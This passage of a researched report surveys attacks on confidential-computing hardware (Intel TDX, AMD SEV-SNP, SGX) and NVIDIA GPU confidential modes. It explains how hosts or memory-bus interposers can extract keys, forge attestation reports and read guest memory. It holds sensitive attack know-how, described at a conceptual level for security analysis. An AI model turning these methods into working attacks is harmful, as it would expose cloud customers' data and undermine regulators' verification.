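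Live migration and support for nested virtual machines added 34,862 lines of code to the TDX module. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues reviewed the new code for Google, with Intel's help, in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (2026). They found one flaw that let a hypervisor take over a trust domain completely and four that leaked the module's memory.

The serious flaw concerned the attributes that control whether a trust domain may move and whether the host may debug it. The module does not allow a trust domain to have both permissions, and it checked this as it imported the attributes. But the import could pause to let the hypervisor do other work, and during the pause the module still accepted a request to set up the same trust domain from scratch. Such a request could fail and still leave debugging on, and the module did not recheck the attributes when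 the import resumed.

The hypervisor could then read the key that protected the transfer and decrypt the virtual machine's memory and registers. The hospital would have checked its attestation report before the move, while debugging was still off. Google's team demonstrated the attack using one server as both origin and destination, so a dishonest operator would not need a second machine.

Only trust domains that allow migration were vulnerable. The attestation report shows this setting, and Swidowski and colleagues advised that, until the fix was fully deployed, customers check that migration was off. Intel changed the module so that nobody can restart set-up once an import has begun. It supplied corrected versions between September and December 2025, before the public disclosure on February 10, 2026.

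The Google team did not review MigTD, a small trusted virtual machine that checks the destination before a move, because it "wasn't considered ready". Kovacs's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software in November 2026. OffSeq's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026), a summary on a vulnerability-tracking site, lists three, all in MigTD, one of which could let an attacker run code remotely. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) describes one that let an attacker bypass authentication, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

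### Transient execution

Reading main memory takes a processor about a hundred times as long as a simple calculation. To avoid waiting, it guesses what the program will do next and starts on that work early. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results. This discarded work is called transient execution. It doesn't change the program's results, but any data it fetched can stay in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

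Suppose the discarded work reads a secret byte with the value 77 and uses it to look up entry 77 in a table of 256 entries. The processor discards both values, but entry 77 stays in the cache. An attacker who times a read of each entry finds that entry 77 loads much faster than the others, and so learns that the secret is 77.

The 2018 Foreshadow attack used transient execution against Intel SGX. The processor blocked the operating system from reading an enclave's page, but before the block took effect, it briefly used the copy in its cache. Encrypting main memory did not prevent this, because data in the cache is unencrypted. Researchers extracted the attestation key from Intel's quoting enclave and could then forge reports, so a flaw that only leaked data also meant that reports could not be trusted to show which software was running. Intel issued microcode that clears the cache when the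 processor leaves an enclave, and replaced the keys.

### Stopping a guest after every instruction

The hypervisor controls when a guest is interrupted. It can set a timer precisely enough to stop the guest after each instruction, a technique called single-stepping. At each stop, it can record how long the instruction took and which page of memory the guest used.

Some simple encryption programs go through the private key bit by bit, squaring a number for every bit and then multiplying only when the bit is 1. An attacker who sees the guest square, multiply, square, square, multiply can tell that the key begins 1, 0, 1. Without single-stepping, the differences would be too brief and noisy to measure reliably.

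Programmers can prevent this by writing code that follows the same sequence of steps whatever the secret is. Good cryptographic libraries do this, but most other software doesn't. Intel added a countermeasure against single-stepping to TDX, but Swidowski and colleagues cite two attacks on TDX, TDXdown and TDXploit, as part of a line of research that has bypassed such defences. SecurityWeek covered TDXdown in October 2024, along with CounterSEVeillance, an attack on AMD's SEV.

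AMD generally does not treat such leaks as failures of SEV-SNP. Researchers found that a hypervisor could learn about a guest through features that measure and divide the use of cache and memory. AMD replied in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* that all the techniques in their paper were outside SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD may therefore leave a known leak unfixed and expect the customer's software to cope with it.

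### Skyfall

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google made public in November 2026, reads data directly instead of inferring it from a program's behaviour. It builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD flaws disclosed in July 2025.

AMD's fastest cache can hold a piece of data in any of several slots. To save time, the processor predicts the slot from a short hash of the address and checks the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly use data from the wrong slot. The earlier attacks exploited hashes of the virtual addresses that programs use. *SKYFALL* shows that the processor also computes these hashes for physical addresses and for memory it uses internally, so an attacker can choose a virtual address whose hash matches that of data they have no permission to read.

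The protected data must also be in the cache when the attacker looks for it. In the attack, the hypervisor ensured this by starting a guest in a way that was bound to fail. The processor loaded part of the guest's saved state before it detected the problem, and it skipped the usual clean-up.

The researchers recovered a guest's saved register values and a disk-encryption key, but they had changed the test guest's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead single-step the guest until the key appeared there, which is plausible, but their key-recovery test did not include that step. They also recovered decrypted microcode patches and protected data from System Management Mode, a privileged mode used by a computer's firmware.

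AMD did treat Skyfall as a flaw to fix, and assigned it CVE-2026-40671. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists new microcode dated August 12 and planned to give server makers platform firmware in November. Skyfall could have exposed the hospital's disk key, and with it every stored scan. A regulator that cared only about which program was running would have less to fear from Skyfall than from Mior, unless someone used a similar leak to steal an attestation key, as in Foreshadow.

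### How often the isolation fails

RMPocalypse, Fabricked, Mior and the TDX migration flaw are four of at least seven attacks published between October 2025 and November 2026 in which host software broke the isolation of a confidential VM. The other three are also attacks on AMD:

- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, in *BREAKFAST*, changed the addresses of devices inside the chip, such as the one that manages power. This tricked the security processor into writing values that the attacker had chosen.
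- Schlüter and Shinde, in *STALEUS*, reconfigured the link between the security processor and the main cores so that the two could see different contents for the same memory. They could then read and write inside a guest that had passed attestation.
- Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, in *StackWarp*, used an undocumented control bit in Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors to shift the pointer that a guest uses to find its temporary data and return addresses. According to SC Media, the attack can recover private keys and bypass password checks.

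That is an average of one every two months, without counting Skyfall or the theft of the root seed from Milan chips. The rate doesn't fairly compare AMD with Intel, because overlapping teams at ETH Zurich produced five of the six AMD attacks. A group that finds one weakness in an interconnect naturally looks for more, and nobody may have examined Intel's hardware as persistently. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* for confidential VMs include two from 2026 on Intel's TDX firmware. The August bulletin covers flaws that could let the host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a guest's memory.

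Severity ratings understate these flaws. The flaw that Schlüter and Shinde exploited in RMPocalypse scores 6.0 out of 10, Google rated Fabricked as medium, and AMD rated StackWarp as low. Scoring systems give lower scores to attacks that require administrator rights, because an administrator can already read everything on an ordinary server. But a confidential VM is supposed to stop an attacker who has those rights.

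### Shared hardware and undocumented parts

Mior, Fabricked, BREAKFAST and STALEUS all work because AMD put a critical table in ordinary memory, which the security processor reaches through an interconnect that the host can partly configure. Schlüter and Shinde similarly blame RMPocalypse on access controls that are spread over several pieces of hardware and leave gaps. AMD can correct each faulty setting, but the interconnect has many settings, and the successive attacks suggest that the company had not checked every one that affects the security processor. Keeping the table in memory on the processor chip would avoid the problem, but a large server's table is far too big to fit there.

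Skyfall and StackWarp exploit circuits that speed up the processor and that the guest shares with the host. The TDX migration flaw was an ordinary programming error in a module that had grown by tens of thousands of lines to support features cloud companies wanted.

Secrecy explains less than it may seem to. AMD published its SEV-SNP firmware source code for one processor generation, Genoa, in August 2023, according to *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024), and Schlüter and Shinde studied firmware source code to understand start-up. But they found that AMD does not publicly describe how the security processor connects to the rest of the chip, and in STALEUS they note that the public code leaves out definitions that matter for security. Intel also keeps some code closed. Swidowski and colleagues could not examine MCHECK, the code that verifies a server's configuration for TDX,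 which they describe as undocumented and complex.

### What patches and version numbers achieve

Intel's answer to this record, in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, is that outside review makes the product safer: "The more eyes that look at product, the stronger it will be." Google Project Zero (2023) examined source code that Intel had not yet released and reported ten confirmed vulnerabilities in the first version of TDX. A later review by Microsoft and Intel found at least six in version 1.5, and Google then found five more.

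Large cloud companies usually install fixes before the public learns of a flaw. Of the eight security bulletins Google Cloud published on confidential VMs between February 2024 and August 2026, seven covered flaws it had already fixed or otherwise mitigated. Some flaws can be fixed without the chipmaker, by patching the operating system. When ETH Zurich researchers used unexpected interrupts to get past login checks in AMD and Intel guests, AMD said the fault was in the Linux kernel, and SecurityWeek reported that kernel patches were available.

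Customers can also require a fix by rejecting reports with old version numbers. For a microcode flaw announced in February 2025, Google listed the minimum safe versions as 4 for the bootloader, 24 for the SEV firmware and 219 for the microcode. Requiring minimum versions also limits the damage from attacks like Mior. A host with vulnerable firmware can make a report show the wrong measurement, but it should not be able to sign the report as a newer version unless it has also stolen the chip's root seed.

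Version numbers do not help until a fix exists. AMD took about eight months to release fixes for RMPocalypse and about as long for Fabricked, which the researchers reported in August 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. OffSeq expects some of the AMD updates announced in November 2026 to arrive as late as 2027. A hospital could move to a cloud company that already has the fix, but a regulator inspecting a company's own servers might have to choose between accepting reports from vulnerable machines and having none.

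Customers have no reason to reject a vulnerable version until researchers report the flaw. RMPocalypse works on Zen 3, the processor generation that introduced SEV-SNP in 2021, so the flaw may have been exploitable for four years. Google's team found no evidence that anyone had used the TDX flaws against Google's customers. This gives some reassurance about intruders, but Google is the host on those machines, and a host trying to deceive a regulator would not disclose any flaw it found.

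## Memory encryption and attacks on the memory bus

Vendors can usually patch the flaws that host software exploits, but they have no patch for physical attacks on the memory bus, the wires that connect a processor to its memory modules. The modules plug into sockets, so anyone who can open the server can fit an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a module and its socket and observes or alters the traffic.

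The page ownership checks in SEV-SNP and TDX run inside the processor, so they don't detect changes made outside it. An interposer can therefore carry out some of the manipulations that Asad and colleagues list, such as restoring an old copy of a page, even though the hypervisor no longer can. The safety of data outside the processor depends on how the processor encrypted it.

### What the memory controller does on each write

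A processor's caches hold data unencrypted. Data moves between the caches and memory in 64-byte cache lines. When a line leaves the chip, the memory controller selects the owner's key, encrypts the line and sends it with its address to the memory module. When the processor reads the line back, the controller decrypts it. Intel (2026) describes this arrangement. The processor's default key depends on a secret in the chip's fuses and on a value that changes at each restart, so a thief who removes a module and reads it elsewhere gets only ciphertext.

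The address stays unencrypted because the memory module needs it to find the data. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues showed in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* that the addresses alone reveal in fine detail how an enclave uses its memory. An observer on the bus can't see requests served from the caches, because they never leave the chip.

Intel encrypts the contents with AES-XTS, a standard way of using the AES cipher for stored data. AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, so each cache line contains four. In simplified form, the controller computes:

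`C = E(P xor T) xor T`

P is the block the program wrote, and C is the ciphertext that goes to memory. E is AES encryption under the owner's key. T is a mask that the controller computes from the block's physical address and a second secret key. The xor operation compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ.

Suppose blocks have only four bits and a program writes 0101 at an address whose mask is 0011. The controller first computes 0101 xor 0011, which is 0110. If E turns 0110 into 1011, the controller then computes 1011 xor 0011 and sends 1000 to memory. At another address, with the mask 1100, the same value becomes 1001 after the first xor. If E turns 1001 into 0010, the ciphertext there is 1110. The different masks therefore hide that the two addresses hold the same value.

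But nothing in the formula changes between writes. If the program overwrites the 0101 at the first address and later writes 0101 there again, the ciphertext is again 1000. Encryption with this property, such as AMD's memory encryption, is called deterministic.

Suppose the hospital's program writes each patient's result, "clear" or "tumour", into the same block. Someone watching the bus sees only two different ciphertexts. If they learn one patient's diagnosis some other way, they can tell which ciphertext means what and read every other result without the key.

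### Integrity and freshness

To protect integrity, the processor can store a message authentication code with each cache line. An attacker who changes the line can't compute the matching code.

Freshness means that memory returns the value last written. An authentication code does not provide this by itself, because an old line still matches its old code. Suppose a program allows three wrong passwords and keeps the number of remaining attempts in memory. An attacker who saves the encrypted line and its code while the number is three can put them back after every two guesses and keep guessing indefinitely, without decrypting anything.

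To detect this, the processor must store some information about the current state of memory where the attacker cannot reach it. Storing a counter on the chip for every line of memory would take far too much space, so early SGX processors used a tree of counters and authentication codes kept mostly in ordinary memory.

Whenever an early SGX processor wrote a protected line, it increased that line's counter. It used the counter in both the encryption and the authentication code, so writing the same value twice gave different ciphertexts. An attacker could otherwise have restored an old line in memory together with its old counter, so the processor put the counters in groups of eight and protected each group with a counter one level up. Those higher counters were grouped and protected in the same way.

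*Memory Encryption Engine* (Gueron, 2016) reports 24 megabytes of counters and codes at the lowest level for 96 megabytes of data. The levels above it took 1.5 megabytes, 192 kilobytes, 24 kilobytes and 3 kilobytes, with the last stored on the processor chip. To pass the check, an attacker who restored an old line would also have to restore its counter and every counter above it, including one on the chip, which the attacker could not change.

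### Why server processors dropped the tree

The tree added about 27 percent to the memory needed for the data, so 96 megabytes of data nearly filled the 128 megabytes that early SGX processors reserved for enclaves. The same layout for 512 gigabytes of data would need about 137 gigabytes of counters and codes, plus either 16 megabytes of on-chip storage or several more tree levels.

More levels mean more traffic, because before using a line, the processor has to check its counter, then the counter above that, and so on until it reaches one already in its cache or on the chip. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, an Intel paper first published in March 2021, cite numerous studies in which this extra traffic slowed programs that used a lot of enclave memory.

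Intel therefore left out the tree when it brought SGX to servers with several processors, and used AES-XTS instead. Memory accesses took only slightly longer than unencrypted ones. The limit on enclave memory rose from 256 megabytes to 512 gigabytes per processor, according to an Intel support note. TDX and SEV-SNP, which must protect whole virtual machines, also don't guarantee freshness.

In comparing the two designs, Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that server SGX no longer has integrity or replay protection against attacks on the hardware. They add in a footnote that its encryption protects secrets only from someone who sees the ciphertext once, not from someone who watches while the data changes. The encryption therefore protects against someone who steals a memory module, but not against someone who leaves an interposer in a running server.

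Intel did keep replay protection on the link between processors. It takes much less overhead there because the two ends can number their messages. Protecting memory from replay requires tracking every line separately, since a program may read a line back months after writing it.

### Logical integrity, cryptographic integrity and ciphertext hiding

The tree had also protected SGX against aliasing, a software attack in which two addresses lead to the same place in memory. Malicious software could change an enclave's data through an address that the processor does not recognise as protected. Johnson and colleagues describe two replacements for this protection, the ownership bit that TDX also uses and a startup check in which trusted firmware confirms that no two protected addresses lead to the same place.

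TDX has two memory integrity modes. In logical integrity mode, the default, it relies on encryption and the ownership bit. In cryptographic integrity mode, the controller also stores a 28-bit authentication code with every line, computed from the ciphertext, the mask, the ownership bit and a secret key. If the code doesn't match when the processor reads the line, the processor gets a fixed pattern marked as invalid. A random change to the line has about a one in 268 million chance of passing the check.

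The controller stores the code in the spare bits that server memory provides for correcting errors, so cryptographic integrity uses no extra memory or bandwidth. But this leaves fewer bits for error correction, and Intel acknowledges that it makes the memory less reliable. A cloud company with many thousands of memory modules, some of which fail every week, might reasonably hesitate to turn on cryptographic integrity.

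Cryptographic integrity does not provide freshness. The authentication code includes no value that changes with every write, so an old memory line restored to the same address with its old code still passes the check. Cryptographic integrity also doesn't make the encryption less predictable.

AMD's ciphertext hiding, which it supports on its Zen 5 server processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a guest's ciphertext. SEV-SNP originally allowed this, so a hostile host could match repeated values using software alone. In 2022 AMD published advice on how programmers could limit the damage. TDX's ownership bit has much the same effect as ciphertext hiding. Neither feature changes what travels over the bus, so an interposer can still read the ciphertext.

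### Four interposers

Researchers published four cheap attacks on the memory bus within about a year. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older generation of server memory, and TEE.fail and DDRop worked on its successor, DDR5. For several years before that, the cost of tapping a memory bus had seemed to protect TEEs. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, and organisations that relied on TEEs often argued that such attacks were practical only in a well-equipped laboratory.

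| Attack | Year | Memory | Reported cost | What the interposer does | TEEs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | Second-hand electronics | Records traffic | SGX |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects addresses | SGX, SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Drops writes | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP |

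### WireTap

In *WireTap*, Seto, Duran and colleagues (2025) attacked SGX on Intel's third-generation Xeon servers with a passive interposer, which reads memory bus traffic without altering it. They built a dictionary matching ciphertexts to their plaintext values and used it to extract the machine's attestation key. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the extraction took no more than 45 minutes.

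The attack works because of how ECDSA, Intel's signature method, handles secrets. For every signature, the signer picks a new secret number k. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s, which satisfy:

`s = (h + r × d) / k`

Here h is the hash of the message and d is the private key. The real calculation keeps only remainders after division by a large prime. Anyone who sees the message and its signature knows h, r and s, so learning k is enough to find d. For example, in ordinary arithmetic, if h is 5, r is 3, s is 13 and k is 2, then d is 7.

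To compute r, the signer multiplies a fixed point on the curve by k. It handles k a few bits at a time, using one entry from a small table for each group. Because the table has few entries, an attacker can learn what each one looks like when encrypted, recognise which one the signer used, and recover those bits of k.

Code that runs the same steps for every secret does not help here, because the values it stores still depend on the secret k, and deterministic encryption makes repeated values recognisable.

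### Battering RAM

A team at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. It followed the 2024 BadRAM attack, in which KU Leuven researchers and their colleagues altered a memory module so that two addresses led to the same location. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, 2025) puts the cost at about $10 and says the attack broke SEV-SNP's attestation. BadRAM needed access to the module only once. AMD responded by adding a startup check for such duplicate addresses, called aliases, which Intel already had.

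A startup check of memory is reliable only if the memory keeps behaving as it did during the check. The Battering RAM interposer passes traffic through correctly while the machine starts, but when the attacker later flips a switch, it redirects protected addresses to memory locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The hardware costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

According to Intel (2025), the attack let the researchers read and write anywhere in SGX's protected memory. SGX is particularly exposed because it encrypts all enclaves with the same key and separates them by access checks inside the processor, which the interposer bypasses.

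WireTap describes the two attacks as complementary, since WireTap mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity. Both target a design that had dropped the tree's protection. Neither worked on servers with DDR5 memory, which include every server that supports TDX.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, including most of the WireTap team, extended their method to DDR5 in *TEE.fail*. Their second-hand equipment cost under $1,000, and they say a hobbyist could assemble the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The interposer observes only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 for SGX and TDX. The attack still works because the host allocates memory and can choose which data passes through that channel.

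The team extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which lets an attacker certify false attestation keys, from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. A customer who rejected every old firmware version would still have accepted reports based on this key.

BuilderNet, a service already in use, relies on TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain without letting the machines' operators exploit what they see. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. They also used forged TDX reports to help pass NVIDIA's attestation for AI workloads that had no TEE protection.

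In a separate test, the team read a private key directly from an enclave belonging to Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its users' data confidential. That key gave them access to the master key shared by all of Secret's validating machines. They did not need to forge an attestation report, so better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have stopped this attack.

Researchers extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on AMD's Zen 5 processors with ciphertext hiding switched on. The VM ran OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose ECDSA code already followed the same steps for every secret.

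### DDRop

DDRop, which De Meulemeester and colleagues presented in September 2026, was the first interposer shown to alter DDR5 memory traffic. Battering RAM's redirection is impractical on DDR5 because of the way DDR5 arranges its commands. DDRop instead makes the memory module discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in memory and decrypts normally the next time the processor reads it.

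The parts for each interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, not counting labour and development. TEE.fail's interposer had to slow the memory bus, which a customer might notice, but DDRop works at full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and then carry out the attack entirely in software. The attacker also needs control of the hypervisor and BIOS, which a dishonest cloud company already has, but does not need a bug in the victim's virtual machine.

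The team mainly targeted TDX's Secure EPT, the encrypted page tables that only the TDX module can change. When the module adds a new page to these tables, it first clears the page by writing empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the page keeps its old contents, which the attacker has prepared to decrypt to working entries. A trust domain that the attacker controls can then reach any physical address in the machine. The researchers report that this step succeeds every time.

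The attacker's next step depends on the TDX mode. In logical integrity mode, the attacker can corrupt the module's records about another customer's trust domain, including the bit that controls debugging. Because the two trust domains have different keys, the corrupted data decrypts to random noise, which switches debugging on about half the time. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 99.9 percent. The hypervisor can then use the debugging interface to copy the victim's memory unencrypted, and afterwards restore the original data so that the victim's attestation looks normal.

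Cryptographic integrity mode blocks this because data written under one trust domain's key fails the check under another's. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers demonstrated the attacks on other customers' machines only in the default mode. The hospital would be considerably safer if its cloud company turned on cryptographic integrity.

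The other attack works in both modes. The attacker starts their own trust domain with any software, then overwrites its launch measurement with that of an approved program. The measurement is encrypted under the same key as the rest of the attacker's trust domain, so the cryptographic integrity check passes. When the trust domain requests a report, the TDX module issues one containing the false measurement.

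As with Mior, a company could use this to pass off an undeclared program as an approved one. A regulator's list of approved chips would not expose the fraud, because the reports would come from the right machine.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Neither vendor accepts these results as failures of its product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM, pointing to its 2021 paper and declining to issue a CVE identifier. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the DDR5 results do not change this position.

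Intel's defence has merit, because the company had already published these limits. Anyone who read the 2021 footnote could have predicted WireTap. The researchers added evidence that the attack was cheap and that it reached the keys on which all of Intel's attestation depends.

The researchers reply that the vendors' threat model does not match what customers think they are buying. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that confidential computing is supposed to protect data "even from the cloud provider", which has physical access to the servers. They point out that a technician could install an interposer, or someone could plant one before delivery. A government could also order a cloud company to give it access to the hardware, in which case the company's honesty and concern for its reputation would not protect the hospital.

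Independent descriptions of TEEs often state the promise without the exception. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says that a TEE "can keep the cloud provider from seeing what is being computed". Intel (2026) makes a similarly broad claim in its platform security report, which advertises "end-to-end protection" for sensitive AI workloads. A customer could easily take that phrase to cover the wires between the processor and its memory.

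The vendors have sometimes acted against attacks that need physical access. AMD added its alias check after BadRAM, even though that attack required access to a memory module. A firmware update was enough to stop BadRAM, but no update can stop an interposer that changes its behaviour after startup. Whether vendors fix an attack or call it out of scope may therefore depend partly on how hard it is to fix.

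Chuang and colleagues found the widest gap between the vendors' threat model and actual use in blockchain networks. Many of these networks let anyone join with their own machine, anywhere, as long as it presents a valid attestation report. The vendors assume that a trustworthy operator guards the hardware, but these networks use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. A regulator inspecting an AI company would likewise need to verify computation without trusting the company that operates the hardware.

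Intel advises people who rely on attestation to find out how well a machine is physically protected. It suggests, much as Sakurai does, that owners use certificates to prove which machines are theirs. A regulator already knows that the machine belongs to the company it is inspecting, so it would learn nothing new from the certificates.

### What current machines can do

Intel has told researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a microcode update, according to Chuang and colleagues. The Battering RAM team confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can fix the problem they found. Owners of current machines can only make particular attacks harder.

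Turning on cryptographic integrity is probably the most useful step for someone protecting data from an outsider. Intel offers it on fifth-generation Xeons and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel recommends this mode against attacks that use memory aliases, such as Battering RAM. The mode also blocks DDRop's attacks on other customers, but it does not stop TEE.fail, which only reads memory traffic.

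Programmers can make encrypted values harder to recognise by storing new random bytes next to each secret in the same 16-byte block, so that the whole block encrypts differently each time. If half of every block is random, secrets take up twice as much memory, and programmers have to rewrite all the code that handles them. A cryptographic library could do this for its keys, but few companies would do it for an entire language model. Adding random bytes also doesn't protect against DDRop, because the old block, including its random bytes, decrypts correctly.

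Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have started to check that machines are in secure data centres, or to accept only listed processors. Such checks stop a hobbyist from joining with a modified server at home, but they make the system depend on the data centre's operator again, which the projects had used TEEs to avoid.

### What a new design would cost

Future processors could use randomised encryption, in which each write mixes in a counter or random number so that repeated values encrypt differently. This would defeat the dictionaries that WireTap and TEE.fail rely on. The processor would have to store that number to decrypt the line later. In early SGX, the counters for individual lines took up an eighth as much space as the data. At that ratio, a server protecting a terabyte would need 128 gigabytes for counters. The spare error-correction bits are too few to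 hold such counters as well as an authentication code.

Randomised encryption does not provide freshness. If an interposer saves an old line with its counter and later returns both, the line still decrypts correctly. To detect this, the processor needs something like the SGX tree, which adds storage and traffic, or a substitute with less overhead.

*SecScale* (2024) proposes replacing the single tree of counters with many smaller structures of authentication codes and letting the processor use data before it has finished checking it. Its rationale is that a security breach in a TEE is so serious that the machine cannot carry on as normal, so detecting it slightly late is acceptable. The design removes much of the waiting that made the SGX tree slow, but it would have to ensure that a program could not send out a secret or a false result before the check finished.

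*SecScale* also says that no other proposal from the preceding three years had combined replay protection, server-sized memory and only a modest slowdown on ordinary hardware. The SecScale design is still academic, and before building it a chipmaker would have to decide that enough customers would pay for protection from their own cloud companies.

Another option is to put the memory inside the processor package, where there is no socket for an interposer. De Meulemeester lists this and stronger cryptography as the two principled remedies for aliasing. An attacker would have to open the package and reach much finer connections without breaking them. But a package has limited room, and the owner cannot add memory later or replace a faulty module. Intel's Xeon Max processors, for example, have 64 gigabytes of memory in the package, while a large server may need to protect a terabyte. For workloads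 that need more memory than the package holds, the alternative is to keep the separate modules and put the whole circuit board in an enclosure that detects tampering.

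## Extending protection to AI accelerators

TDX and SEV-SNP protect only the main processor's memory, but the hospital would normally run its diagnostic model on a GPU. The GPU's own memory holds the model's weights and its activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. AI accelerators already keep their main memory inside the package, but data travels there over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection between a processor and its devices.

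The host controls that connection. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an administrator of an ordinary server can read the GPU's memory and change its settings over PCIe. Every scan the hospital sent to the GPU could therefore be exposed, even if its confidential VM had no flaws.

### NVIDIA's confidential mode

NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protection of a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine to a GPU. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

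When a Hopper GPU starts, permanent code in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, and each piece then checks the next. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, add that the hardware prevents firmware changes until the next reset. NVIDIA sets a unique device key in each GPU's fuses and certifies it. The GPU derives a separate attestation key from a fused secret and its firmware measurements, and certifies it with the device key.

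The driver, the software in the confidential VM that operates the GPU, then opens an encrypted session with the GPU. The two use SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) to agree on a shared secret, much as in TLS. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic.

Like other devices, the GPU can normally reach only the virtual machine's shared memory. The driver therefore encrypts a scan and places it in a part of that memory called a staging buffer. The GPU fetches the scan, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way. The host can read the staging buffer, but it contains only ciphertext.

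This encryption is stronger than what TDX and SEV-SNP use for main memory. It mixes a counter into every message, so the same scan sent twice gives different ciphertexts. The receiver keeps its own count, so it rejects an old message that is sent again.

In confidential mode the GPU also blocks outside access to its protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading all 4.2 million register addresses on an H100. With confidential mode on, 99.78 percent returned zero, and 1,042 still returned other values. The GPU turns off its performance counters in this mode because they could leak information about a workload. A developer mode turns them back on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

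The GPU's attestation report contains up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. A verifier compares them with values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware release. It also checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, so NVIDIA can quickly withdraw trust in a single GPU. The verifier can run inside the confidential VM or as a remote service. The driver accepts no work until software in the VM marks the GPU as ready.

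The expected values come from NVIDIA, so the report identifies NVIDIA's firmware, not the customer's model. The hospital still needs the confidential VM's measurement to learn which software is sending work to the GPU.

### Unencrypted memory inside the package

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the GPU's package. NVIDIA considers this memory safe from common physical tools such as interposers, and its threat model excludes attackers who open the package. Gu and colleagues say such an attack is technically difficult and would probably ruin the chip.

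Consistent with this reasoning, NVIDIA (2025) states in release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, whose memory is outside the GPU package, encrypts traffic to that memory. Leaving HBM unencrypted also avoids slowing the GPU's calculations. The risk of leaving it unencrypted matters more to a regulator than to the hospital, because a company with thousands of GPUs can afford to ruin some.

### Direct access and encrypted links

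Staging buffers require extra copying, and the main processor has to do the encryption in software. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) would let a GPU read and write a confidential VM's private memory directly, but both the GPU and the main processor must support it. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO.

Under TDISP, trusted software or firmware on the processor's side checks the GPU's identity and measurements. It passes the evidence to the confidential VM, which decides whether to admit the GPU. The hardware then encrypts the PCIe traffic and marks packets that belong to the trusted connection. A unit in the processor restricts the GPU to the memory of the VM that admitted it.

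NVIDIA designed Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, to support TDISP, but customers still had to use staging buffers in mid-2026. Gu and colleagues note that Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, with more support to follow. In June, Asad and Grunseid (2026) wrote in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system of Intel processors and B200 GPUs.

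Large models also need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connection. Hopper has a mode that gives all eight GPUs in a server to one confidential VM, but it leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to preserve speed, so someone who tapped the links could read or alter the data. Blackwell encrypts this traffic. In August 2025 NVIDIA's software still allowed only one Blackwell GPU per confidential VM, but NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, published in 2026, lists support for up to eight.

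| Product and mode | GPUs per confidential VM | Traffic between processor and GPU | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted, through staging buffers | None |
| Hopper, multiple GPUs | 8 | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Unencrypted |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted, through staging buffers | Encrypted |

NVIDIA announced a larger system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, in January 2026. TechVerda's *Nvidia's Rubin* (2026) says the system encrypts every connection in a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. VentureBeat describes AMD's Helios as an alternative based on open standards. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that NVIDIA GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

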